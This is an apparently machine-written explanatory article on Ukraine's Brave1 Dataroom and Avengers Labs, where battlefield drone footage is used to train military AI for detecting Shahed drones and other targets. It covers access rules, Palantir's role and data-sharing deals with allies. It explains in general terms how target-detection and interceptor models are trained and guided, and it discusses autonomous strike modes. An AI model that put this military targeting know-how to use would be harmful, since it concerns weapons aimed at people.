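# Brave1 Dataroom: Ukraine's battlefield data for training military AI

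## Ukraine's combat footage and the Brave1 cluster before 2026

Brave1 Dataroom is a secure computing environment in which Ukrainian defence companies train and test artificial intelligence (AI) models on images of real aerial targets. The main targets are Shahed-type drones, the Iranian-designed, long-range one-way attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. The Dataroom belongs to Brave1, Ukraine's state cluster for defence technology. *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (Hubina, 2026) reported that it opened on 20 January 2026. According to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the images come from material that service members collected in the war. When the Dataroom opened, Ukraine had been filming the war from the air for almost four years and organising help for companies that might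 use the footage for about three.

### How a model learns from images

A computer stores a video frame as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one pixel. Computer vision software uses those numbers to identify and locate objects, such as a drone about forty pixels wide in the upper left corner. Modern systems learn to do this from annotated frames, in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and named it.

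To train a model to distinguish a Shahed from a bird or a light aircraft, a program gives it a frame without the annotation, and the model returns a box and a probability for each label. Early on, it may label a dark speck that is actually a Shahed as 20 per cent Shahed, 70 per cent bird and 10 per cent aircraft. The program then calculates the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label (here −ln 0.2, about 1.6), and adds a penalty if the box is in the wrong place. It works out how a small change in each of the model's internal weights would affect the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of frames, the model may give the same speck a 90 per cent probability of being a Shahed, reducing the error to about 0.1.

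The model learns whatever patterns separate the labels, including irrelevant ones. If every Shahed in the collection flies under a clear sky and every bird under cloud, the model may learn to recognise cloud. The training images therefore need to vary. CEPA, a Washington research institute, quotes Ruslan Prylypko of the Ukrainian volunteer group Aerorozvidka as saying that a company building a system against Shaheds has no use for pictures of tanks, but needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, adds that weather, time of day and type of sensor should also vary.

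A model trained only on footage from ordinary cameras will do badly on thermal footage, and vice versa, because the same drone looks quite different in each. An ordinary camera records reflected light, so it captures a drone's outline, colour and markings by day but almost nothing at night. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so an engine and its exhaust stand out against a cold night sky. The thermal picture is usually coarser and has no colour, and birds also show up in it because they are warm. A developer of drone AI for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that night thermal tracking and daylight optical tracking each need their own training and evaluation (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, 2026).

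Developers divide their annotated frames into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the model and tune settings, such as how confident it must be before it raises an alarm. They hold back the test set until the end, to measure the finished model on examples that played no role in building it. All the frames from one flight have to go into the same set, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. If one is used for training and the next for testing, the model gets credit for memorising the first.

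The test yields more than one number. If the test frames contain 100 Shaheds and the model raises 90 alarms, 80 of them correct, its recall (the share of real Shaheds it found) is 80 per cent and its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) is 89 per cent. With low recall, an interceptor unit misses drones; with low precision, it sends interceptors after birds. A figure labelled only "accuracy" could mean recall, precision or another measure.

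Ukrainian companies usually take a publicly available model that can already recognize everyday objects and retrain it on footage from the front, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). This reduces the number of frames a company needs, but someone still has to supply and label them.

### DELTA, Avengers and the growth of the archive

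Much of the organised material sits in and around DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battle management system, which gathers drone video and other reports on a shared map. DELTA began with Aerorozvidka, a group that was experimenting with reconnaissance drones in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The group's data reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire. A co-founder told The New York Times that the army resisted the resulting software for years and kept using paper maps (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026, *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*). *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dates the start of DELTA to 2016 and its transfer to the Ministry of Defence to 2023. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered every level of the forces to use it.

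DELTA is valuable as a store of examples because it deletes nothing and its users sort the material as they work. By late 2024, according to CSIS, soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month, each with a classification, an image and a source. In Vezha, DELTA's streaming module, AI flags a probable object in a drone's video and a human then classifies it as specifically as the evidence allows, as a "howitzer" if that is clear and otherwise as "unknown". Later sightings of the same object attach to the same record, according to Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. A map entry still needs more work to become a training example, which requires a box around the right pixels in the right frame.

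Avengers, the system that automatically detects targets in drone video inside DELTA, took that further step. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, gives the fullest account of its origins. A team of volunteers started it in 2022, when Russian columns were moving along Ukrainian highways, and annotated video from fixed roadside cameras. After the Russians withdrew from the north, vehicles no longer drove freely past the cameras, and the footage and the models trained on it became much less useful. The team then switched to drone video, in which the same tank may appear at any size and from any height or angle.

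No commercial product could classify Russian equipment in such video, so the team first had to create training examples. The ministry lacked the staff, and volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling. To keep their work consistent, the team wrote common rules on matters such as resolution, season and metadata, and called the result a "universal military data set". It also assembled a separate collection, with no overlap, that shows a given tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes or beneath an anti-drone net. CSIS calls this a validation dataset, but its purpose is that of a test set, to benchmark models on unseen material. The team also found that several small models, each for one kind of drone or image, performed better than a single large one. Developers therefore use the universal set mainly as a collection from which they select the data a particular task requires.

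In September 2024 the ministry announced that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras (*12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*). It did not say whether a vehicle filmed by two drones was counted twice. A year later Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said the system was 70 per cent accurate and took an average of 2.2 seconds to detect a target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). He did not define accuracy, so the figure could refer to missed vehicles or false alarms. Detection at night was still in development.

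### How much footage there is

The most commonly cited figure for the amount of Ukrainian combat footage is 2 million hours, or 228 years. It is an estimate by Oleksandr Dmitriev and covers only the archive of OCHI, the non-profit Ukrainian system he founded and runs. OCHI is separate from Avengers and brings together the video feeds of more than 15,000 drone crews. Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, reported the figure for Reuters on 20 December 2024. OCHI's engineers built the system in 2022 to let commanders see all the drone feeds in their area side by side, and only later began to store the video. Dmitriev estimated that the archive was growing by five or six terabytes a day. Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*, credits the 2 million hours to Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on the Russian military, but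 in the Reuters report Bendett only comments on the value of such a collection.

Very little of this kind of footage is ready for training. At 30 frames a second, OCHI's 2 million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames. In March 2026 the ministry reported in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners for AI model training* that its own annotated collection contained "millions" of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. That collection is separate from OCHI's, but for scale, ten million annotated frames would equal roughly one in 20,000 of OCHI's.

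Another common figure, 9,000 drones, has been misreported. *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* has more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones "in the air", but the original figure is a daily total. According to Censor.NET's *Drone war*, Colonel Ivan Pavlenko of the General Staff told Bloomberg in 2025 that Ukraine used between 7,000 and 9,000 drones a day, including strike, reconnaissance and logistics drones. DroneXL (2025) also gives 9,000 as a daily figure. If each drone flew for half an hour, fewer than 200 would be in the air at any moment on average. The daily total is plausible, since Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025) quotes the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as reporting more than 304,000 drone missions in November 2025, or about 10,000 a day.

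The best-documented figure is the ministry's count of 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* gives a partial breakdown: nearly 240,000 hits on personnel, 62,000 on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on strike and reconnaissance drones. The record is this complete because soldiers are rewarded for sending in their video. Units earn points for each confirmed hit and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace, and DELTA stores the records and confirmations, as the ministry explains in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

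A collection that grows in this way is skewed towards successful attacks on the kinds of target that earn points, but a detection model also needs footage of empty fields, misses and harmless objects. Aerial targets, the Dataroom's first subject, make up a small part of the collection. The 32,000 drones account for just under 4 per cent of the year's confirmed strikes, and only some of them were Shaheds.

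### What Brave1 does

Brave1 was created to address a different problem: getting a new product from the workshop to the front was slow and confusing. Its founders presented it in Kyiv on 26 April 2023. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy's *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023) lists six founders: the ministries of economy, defence, digital transformation and strategic industries, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, and the National Security and Defence Council. Developers submit projects through Brave1's portal, and military experts review them. If the experts approve a project, its developer can get a grant, help with patents and investors, and a chance to show the product to the forces and hear how it performed.

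In its first year the cluster registered more than 1,600 developments from about 1,000 producers, according to Ukrinform's *More than 1,600 developments registered on Brave1 platform*. Sixty of them had passed codification, the approval that lets the state buy a product. The cluster's 189 grants totalled 3.3 million dollars, or about 17,000 dollars each. The General Staff set 12 priority fields, including AI. In 2025 Brave1 added an online marketplace, Brave1 Market, where units order equipment directly. Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military* reports over 1,000 products on it. Brave1 therefore had a register of companies, a procedure for checking them and a channel to the units that would use their products before it had any data to offer.

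### Plans and forerunners in 2025

The Dataroom's closest precursor was already operating within the Avengers project. Bondar's study describes how vetted developers could train models on selected portions of the universal dataset without obtaining the sensitive material. For example, a drone manufacturer could request footage that matched its product in altitude, camera and resolution, then train its algorithm inside the platform's protected environment. The study does not report how many companies had done so.

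On 17 July 2025 Brave1 announced "Test in Ukraine", a programme open to foreign makers of drones, robots and electronic warfare equipment. It also covered AI products, according to Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies*. Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons in war* describes the procedure. A company ships its system to Ukraine and trains the users online, then Ukrainian forces try it out and send back a report. The company learns how its product performed but gets no archive of data to train AI on. Counts of the early interest differ widely. Defense Mirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine* reports 45 applicants, whereas Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, spoke in late August of nearly 1,000 applications and 50 products on their way.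 He may have been counting products rather than companies, or including applications under other schemes.

Fedorov made the second remark in an interview for Reuters' *Ukraine sees 'priceless' digital battlefield data trove as key to West's support* (2025). The interview is also the clearest statement of policy on the data from that year. He called the data "priceless for any country" and one of Ukraine's "cards" in dealing with its allies, alluding to Donald Trump's remark to Volodymyr Zelenskyy that he had no cards. He said demand was very high, but Ukraine was "very careful" about sharing and was still working out how to organise it. In September, Macaulay recounts, Fedorov told the news site Resilience Media that it was important to test in Ukraine and for partners to understand its innovation cycle. Neither he nor Brave1 is on record as announcing a data room in 2025.

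## The launch in January 2026: data, access rules and Palantir's role

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and Ministry of Defence each announced the Dataroom. Mykhailo Fedorov had just moved from the digital ministry to the defence ministry. The Ministry of Defence's fuller announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment*, lists five partners: the two ministries, the Armed Forces, the Scientific Research Institute of Military Intelligence, and Palantir Technologies, an American maker of data-analysis software.

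The division of labour between the five is only partly public. Palantir supplies the software, and service members collected the raw data. In *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"*, Lunden (2026) reported for the news site Resilience Media that the Ministry of Defence, the Armed Forces and the institute would all contribute data and use the results. Neither ministry described a separate task for the Ministry of Digital Transformation, although that ministry helped to found Brave1. Nor did they say who turns raw footage into training examples, which had been the slow part of the work on Avengers.

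### The first datasets

The Dataroom opened with what the Ministry of Defence called structured visual and thermal datasets of aerial targets, including Shaheds, which the ministry promised to expand gradually. The government site Digital State UA called them "curated" instead in *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. Both words imply that someone has sorted the images, but they don't establish that every frame is annotated.

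According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the datasets covered various types of aerial target by June, but the ministry did not list them. The types matter because Russia flies cheap decoys alongside its Shaheds, and a classifier trained without examples of decoys will probably misidentify them as Shaheds. At the launch, the ministries also did not mention radar tracks or sound recordings, which are other ways to find drones in the dark.

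### Why air defence came first

In a LinkedIn post, Fedorov called Shahed-type drones "the most urgent task" (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). He wrote that interceptor drones were already working well, but that defending against thousands of targets required machines that could find and engage them with little help. The same week, the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, told the news site LB.ua that Russia could make more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000.

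Suppose, to use invented but plausible times, that a pilot needs ten minutes to launch an interceptor, find a Shahed and chase it down, and that a raid takes half an hour to cross the area the pilot can reach. Each pilot could then attempt three interceptions. Even if every attempt succeeded, stopping 400 drones would take 134 pilots, all in the right place, and stopping 1,000 would take 334. If software did the finding and chasing, one person could supervise several interceptors at once, and the supply of trained pilots would matter much less.

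An interceptor of this kind repeats three steps many times a second. A detection model finds the target in the camera image, a classifier identifies it, and a guidance program converts the target's movement across the image into steering commands. Annotated still frames are enough to train the detection model and the classifier. The guidance program requires sequences of frames, preferably with a record of the interceptor's speed and heading. The Ministry of Defence invited companies to work on everything from detection to "autonomous interception algorithms", but the only data it described were visual and thermal images.

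It is not entirely clear how much autonomy the ministries wanted. Hubina reported that the Ministry of Digital Transformation had in mind systems that detect and intercept Russian drones without human intervention, but neither ministry said whether a person would still have to approve the attack. In a 2026 interview, UNITED24 Media's *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that people should be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug", though he was talking about battlefield AI in general. The government's air defence goals, also given in the interview, are to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95 per cent.

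### How a company gets in

Only Ukrainian defence developers could apply, mainly, as Gosselin-Malo explains, because the data are so sensitive. According to Digital State UA, Ukraine might later use the Dataroom to share battle-tested algorithms with its allies, which is less risky than sharing the footage used to train them. Foreign companies could get training data separately through Avengers Labs. The government's general rules on such access, Resolution No. 310, followed in March.

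An eligible company first requests access to a dataset through an online form linked from the announcement. The ministry published no selection criteria or timetable. The access instructions in *Brave1 and Palantir launch Dataroom, a platform for testing and training AI*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, consist only of the link and a note that developers would have to pass a security check.

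That check is mandatory. The Ministry of Defence calls it a "security compliance procedure", which could mean an inspection of the whole company, including its owners, its computers and how it stores secrets. Digital State UA wrote of "security clearance", and Palantir told Lunden that only people with the requisite clearance would get access, so the state may vet individual engineers as well. There is no public information on who carries out the check, how long it takes or what would make a company fail.

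Once inside the Dataroom, a company trains, validates and tests its own model. To compare companies' results, Brave1 would need a test set hidden from all of them, because developers who can see the test frames can tune their models to those frames. The ministry has not said whether such a set exists.

The finished model has to leave the environment to run on the small computer aboard an interceptor. The announcements do not cover this step. Under the earlier Avengers arrangement that Bondar described, developers never obtained the sensitive material itself, and the phrase "secure environment" suggests the same here. However, a trained model can retain traces of the images it was trained on, and Russian engineers who recover a crashed interceptor could study what its software recognises. Protecting the data therefore depends partly on what Brave1 allows to leave the environment.

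### Terms that are not public

Companies would have to apply without knowing whether the first collection held thousands of images or millions, because the ministries gave no count. The ministries also did not mention fees or say how much computing power was available, which determines how long a training run takes and how many companies can work at the same time.

The legal terms are no clearer. As late as November 2026, in *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, EconoTimes found nothing in the official releases about the partnership's financial terms, who owns the datasets, or whether Palantir may access them, keep them or use them elsewhere. Ownership of the trained models is also unclear. A company that has trained a Shahed detector on state data may well want to sell it abroad, and the launch announcements don't specify whether it would need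 permission or owe the state a share.

### What Palantir supplies

Palantir's software combines scattered records so that armies, governments and companies can search and analyse them in one place. The company had been in Ukraine for almost four years when the Dataroom opened. Karp travelled to Kyiv in 2022, met Volodymyr Zelenskyy and offered him Palantir's products, according to UNITED24 Media. Palantir later opened an office in the city and worked closely with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Gosselin-Malo describes one of the products in use, MetaConstellation, which collects and displays data on Russian positions and equipment from commercial satellites, drones and other sensors. Lunden lists mine clearance and predicting where to direct fire as other uses. Palantir also signed an agreement with Ukraine's economy ministry in London on 3 March 2024, according to a photo caption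 in *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash* (Mukhina, 2026).

Karp has given different accounts of how much Ukraine depends on Palantir. He once credited the company with "most of the targeting in Ukraine", but he told UNITED24 Media that "parts of that system are us" and that Ukrainians had built a large part of it.

Palantir provides the platform on which the companies work in the Dataroom. Neither ministry named the product or said whose servers it runs on. According to Digital State UA, Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, said Ukrainian engineers would benefit from access to both advanced military software and unique wartime data. Lunden quotes him as saying of the data at Davos, in the week of the launch, "There is no other country that has, sadly, that data asset."

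Gosselin-Malo's article describes the Dataroom as a workspace in which Ukrainian companies train and validate their algorithms. Gwara Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported the same from Brave1's announcement, and the Ministry of Defence wrote of companies training "their own AI models". Some headlines gave a different impression. The one above Gosselin-Malo's article refers to feeding data "to Palantir AI", which suggests that Palantir's own models learn from the footage, but that is not the Dataroom's stated purpose. The contract would determine whether Palantir may also learn from the data, but neither side has published it.

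### The dispute over relying on Palantir

Six weeks before the launch, the Swiss online magazine Republik reported a warning about Palantir from inside the Swiss army. Fichter, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb*, used freedom-of-information requests to trace seven years in which the company tried and failed to win Swiss federal authorities as customers. They also obtained a report of about 20 pages that army staff wrote after Mosley approached the army's chief, Thomas Süssli, at a security conference in 2024. Süssli received the report in December 2024.

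The staff found the software's capabilities "impressive" but advised the army to look for alternatives. They feared that the army would depend on an American supplier and lose control of its data, and they could not establish who would have access to whatever it shared. Because Palantir is based in the United States, they wrote, the American government and intelligence services might be able to view sensitive data. Fichter and colleagues cite no case in which this happened, and the Swiss defence department called the wording a precautionary risk assessment.

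The risk exists even if Palantir acts in good faith, because the US CLOUD Act allows US authorities to reach data that American companies store anywhere in the world, as the German monthly Blätter notes. Other European forces have drawn similar conclusions. Germany's armed forces have excluded Palantir from contracts, according to the Financial Times article *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*, reprinted by Swissinfo.

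Palantir rejects the Swiss assessment. A spokesperson told Lunden that there was "no truth to it whatsoever" and that contractual, procedural and technical controls leave customers in full charge of their data. The head of its privacy team, Courtney Bowman, complained that the army staff had relied on a limited set of search-engine results. Heise online's *Palantir vs. the "Republik"* points out that he gave no evidence for this. EconoTimes also quotes a 2020 blog post in which Palantir wrote that it does not and cannot reuse or transfer clients' data "for our own purposes". This general policy addresses the fear that Palantir might exploit the data, but not the Swiss staff's concern about what the American government might obtain.

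Palantir then asked the commercial court in Zurich to make Republik publish 23 counterstatements. The court dismissed 22 and allowed one, about the origins of Palantir's Foundry software. The ruling does not establish that the army staff were right because, according to heise online, Swiss courts do not examine whether the disputed statement is true in such cases.

It is unclear how far the Swiss warning applies to the Dataroom. The Swiss army staff finished their report more than a year before the Dataroom opened, and they were assessing a possible purchase for their own forces. Lunden connected the two in her report on the launch and wrote that the Swiss forces had "cancelled their use" of Palantir, but according to Fichter and colleagues they had never been customers. In Ukraine, the risk would depend mostly on where the data are stored and who can decrypt them. An American order served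 on Palantir could produce a great deal of data if the company hosts them or its engineers can log in to maintain the system, but it would produce very little if the Ukrainian state runs the software on its own servers and holds the encryption keys.

Critics in Ukraine have focused on what the country gets in return. Valerii Markus, a serviceman and former chief sergeant, raised the question in a Facebook post, EconoTimes reports. In a September 2026 interview, covered by the broadcaster 24 Канал in *Слили просто так* (2026), Iryna Terekh, a co-founder of the Ukrainian arms maker Fire Point, argued that the state was giving away something it could have turned into an export product. She was not discussing the Dataroom in particular. According to the 24 Канал report, all of Ukraine's military information-sharing systems are linked to Palantir's cloud storage. Officials have not confirmed this,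 and it goes well beyond the "parts" that Karp claims for his company.

Fedorov's move into business has since raised a question of propriety. Zelenskyy dismissed him in July 2026 (Poensgen, 2026, *Palantir-sjefen hjelper Fedorov*). At the start of September, Fedorov announced a defence technology company with Karp as its first major investor (Murdoch, 2026, *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing*). Tetiana Nikolaienko, deputy head of the public anti-corruption council attached to the Ministry of Defence, immediately objected. She said that the ministry under Fedorov had given Palantir military data, and that Karp had then invested in the former minister's business (ZN.UA, *Військові дані в обмін на інвестиції?*). She offered no proof that the investment was made in return for the data. She compared the case with the rules at the state's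 Defence Procurement Agency, where employees who leave for the private sector may not handle contracts with the agency for a year.

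## Avengers Labs, access for allies and the merger, March to November 2026

While Brave1 was admitting companies to the Dataroom, the Ministry of Defence was preparing a second platform, Avengers Labs, based on the annotated frames used for its Avengers detection system. The ministry's engineers built it, and foreign partners could apply to use it. By the end of November, the ministry and Brave1 were planning to merge the two, with Avengers Labs as the main platform.

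### The Cabinet decision of 12 March

On 12 March 2026 the Cabinet of Ministers adopted Resolution No. 310, the legal basis for training AI models on Ukrainian battlefield data. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko announced it on Telegram the same day, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). She described an experimental project in which arms manufacturers would train models on a platform developed by the Ministry of Defence, without direct access to sensitive databases.

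Mykhailo Fedorov, then still defence minister, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) that the platform was based at the ministry's Centre for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, the team behind DELTA.

Svyrydenko argued for opening the data. She wrote that companies wanted it because nobody else had anything like it, and that the armed forces would get better means of finding and striking the enemy in return. Fedorov said Ukraine "must defeat Russia in every technological cycle", and wanted drones that detect targets faster and help people make decisions. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that foreign allies and companies had also been asking for the datasets, because models need them to learn the shapes and behaviour of people and machines on a battlefield.

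The Cabinet had permitted access and set the conditions, which headlines that day described as Ukraine opening its data to allies. The ministry did not announce that the platform was open to Ukrainian companies until August, or to the first British companies until the autumn.

### What Resolution No. 310 requires

*Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, summarises the resolution in detail. Participants get access to software created by the Ministry of Defence or by military units and institutions under it. They may use it to train, configure and test AI models and to assess their quality. This description fits Avengers Labs better than the Dataroom, which runs on Palantir's software. It is unclear whether the resolution applied to the Dataroom.

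A company can qualify by supplying the State Customer Service (the ministry's procurement body), holding a state defence contract, having official status as critical to the needs of the armed forces, or appearing in the electronic register of bidders and contractors. Asters presents these as examples, so there may be other routes. The register is probably the easiest route for a young company that has never sold to the state.

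The company then writes to the ministry, in any form it likes, with details of its legal status and chief executive. It must also show that it is under no sanctions and has no links with Russia, which the resolution calls the aggressor state. The ministry has 30 days to review the proposal. If the company meets the requirements, the two sides sign an agreement that covers:

- the territory and period in which the company may use the software, on a non-exclusive basis
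- whether the company pays
- confidentiality, and how the ministry will monitor compliance
- liability for breaches, and how the parties settle disputes
- whether the company may bring in subcontractors

The ministry had published nothing comparable for the Dataroom.

Ukraine does not demand a standard return for the data. Ukrainian companies can use the ministry's intellectual property free of charge, while each agreement with a foreign user must settle whether that user pays. Asters mentions no set fees and lists no duty to give the state a copy of the trained model or a share of the income from it. In April the government approved a separate policy on intellectual property in the defence industry, under which the parties should agree in writing who owns the results of development. That policy covers technologies that the public sector created or the state paid for. A model that a private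 company develops at its own expense but trains on state data does not clearly belong to either group.

The ministry may admit another country's defence authorities under a treaty or an agreement on access to the software. The resolution excludes Russia, states with serious failings in controlling money laundering and terrorist financing, states under EU restrictions on transfers of military goods, and states on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. A company from an allied country must therefore seek access through its own government.

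### Avengers Labs opens to Ukrainian companies

The ministry announced the opening on 10 August 2026, the date Rozouvan (2026) gives for the release in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Fedorov had left office in July. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA, and its staff keep adding material that is useful in combat. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shaheds and reconnaissance drones.

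Five million frames would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, but their value lies more in their variety. In March the ministry mentioned tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000, each would contribute 100 frames on average, or a little over three seconds of video. The ministry argues that a private company could hardly build a dataset of this size and quality, which is plausible because a company would need both access to the flights and people to label the results.

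Models trained on the data have two common uses, according to the ministry. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of its flight, so it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. In the other, an unmanned system goes to an assigned area, finds a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry did not say whether that logic includes a person approving the strike. A detector that misses some targets may still be useful in the first case, because the operator has already chosen the target, but in the second a model error can send a weapon at the wrong object.

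The first companies had already signed licence agreements with the ministry when it announced the opening. Others could apply through a website. The ministry checks that an applicant's owners and managers have no ties to Russia, that the company owns no business there, and that neither Ukraine nor an international body has put it under sanctions. The company must also have no premises or operations in occupied territory.

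| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Visual and thermal images of aerial targets; size not given at the launch | 5 million annotated frames of ground and aerial targets, mostly from DELTA |
| Software | Palantir's | The ministry's own, from the team behind DELTA |
| Operator | Brave1, with the Ministry of Defence | The Ministry of Defence |
| Eligible users | Ukrainian defence developers that pass a security check | Ukrainian companies that meet the criteria of Resolution No. 310; partner countries |

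Both collections included pictures of Shaheds. The ministry did not say how many of the 5 million frames show aerial targets, so the Dataroom may have had at least as many pictures of Shaheds despite its smaller range. A company working on interceptors had reason to want both collections.

### The British agreement

Two weeks later, on 24 August, Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. In *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, the UK government called it a "landmark AI deal" that would give British companies and researchers access to Avengers Labs. The detailed terms followed in September. Wes Streeting was the British defence secretary on both occasions.

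The *Joint Declaration of Intent* that the two leaders signed, which the UK government has published in full, promises less than the press release. It expresses a shared political intention, creates no legal obligations and does not name Avengers Labs. The two governments plan to work together on models and on secure ways to share data and computing power, to coordinate their companies, and to support research on subjects such as autonomy and synthetic data. They promise to respect each other's sovereignty over data and to apply safeguards in line with national law. They would start with pilot projects and bring forward further arrangements "within the next few months".

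In return for the data, Britain offered the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies. The declaration does not specify amounts of money, computing power or staff, so it is hard to compare the two sides' contributions. But Ukraine gave up little by signing, because access to the data still depended on later arrangements that Ukraine could shape.

The first pilot projects went beyond drones. They involve three British companies, Sintela (fibre-optic sensing), Mind Foundry (AI) and Skyral (modelling and simulation software), according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. One project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. Footsteps or vehicles above a cable shake it slightly and alter the light travelling through it, and a model can learn to tell the patterns apart. Drone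 images would be of little use for this, so the Ukrainian data probably include something other than the annotated frames. The other project explores low-power chips for drones and robots.

The cable system was about to go into use at a British defence site, to protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors" who try to gather intelligence. The British government is also considering it for airports, prisons and railways. Ukraine's war data would then help monitor civilians in peacetime Britain, and the declaration's only limits on such uses are general references to safe, responsible AI and proportionate governance. The planned military uses are closer to the data's original purpose. A defence source told Rozouvan on 27 August that Britain was considering decision support and target identification.

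The September terms were more specific. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reported on 25 September that Britain's Ministry of Defence had invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The ministry was particularly interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. dpa-AFX's *British Companies To Access Key Ukraine Data To Develop AI Drone Swarms* (2026) adds that the models are meant for advanced swarms of drones that coordinate their movements. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reports that Ukraine's ministry expected the British companies to begin soon and said Ukrainian companies were already using the platform.

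Britain was the first foreign country to join Avengers Labs, where British companies can train models as well as receive data. British officials told Livingstone that Kyiv had never before opened its wartime data to an outside government, but that is too broad. Ukraine had already shared training data with allies, as Livingstone notes, and in April Fedorov announced that German partners would get data from DELTA and other systems to train their models, according to Antoniuk.

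### The Danish letter of intent

Denmark followed in November. Singsit (2026), in *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, reported on 19 November that the two countries had signed a letter of intent to expand cooperation on AI and data for defence. This is less firm than "agree" in the headline suggests, because a letter of intent normally records what the parties plan to do and leaves the obligations for a later contract. Its legal weight is similar to that of the British declaration, which the British government also called a deal.

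About a week later, the Ukrainian technology magazine Компьютерное Обозрение wrote that Ukraine had already begun working with Britain and Denmark in Avengers Labs and had given both the chance to train models there (Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026)). Since this was so soon after the letter, it probably means that Denmark was allowed to take part, not that Danish companies were already training models. The magazine does not mention Germany among the platform's partners, which suggests that the April arrangement runs through another channel.

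### How models train on data that stay inside

Resolution No. 310 prohibits any direct access that would let someone extract, copy, transfer or publish the contents of the ministry's databases. The ministry applies the same rule to its allies. According to Livingstone, British companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset.

The ministry has not described the technical arrangement, but platforms of this kind generally train models on their own servers and do not release the frames. A developer uploads the model and the program that trains it, sees results such as precision and recall on the test set, then changes the program and runs it again. When training is finished, the developer receives the model's weights.

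Engineers usually improve a detector by looking at the frames on which it failed, for example to find out that it misses tanks under netting. Letting developers view those frames on a screen would make this work much faster, but someone could photograph the screen. If they see only numbers, the frames are safer, but the mistakes are harder to understand. The public terms do not specify whether developers can view the frames or only the numbers.

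The ministry also anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting. A single frame can reveal a position through its background or the drone's flight record, but this information loses value once the unit has moved. However, Russia keeps changing its camouflage and drones, and a model trained on older frames will be slower to recognise the new versions. The length of the delay is not public.

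Keeping the data on the platform helps Ukraine to protect its soldiers and to bargain with allies, because it can end an ally's access but could not take back a copied dataset. Fedorov had called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in 2025, and this arrangement lets Ukraine use it in more than one negotiation. It also partly answers Iryna Terekh's complaint that the state was giving away a possible export product, since the ministry could charge foreign users for continued access.

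### What a trained model can carry out

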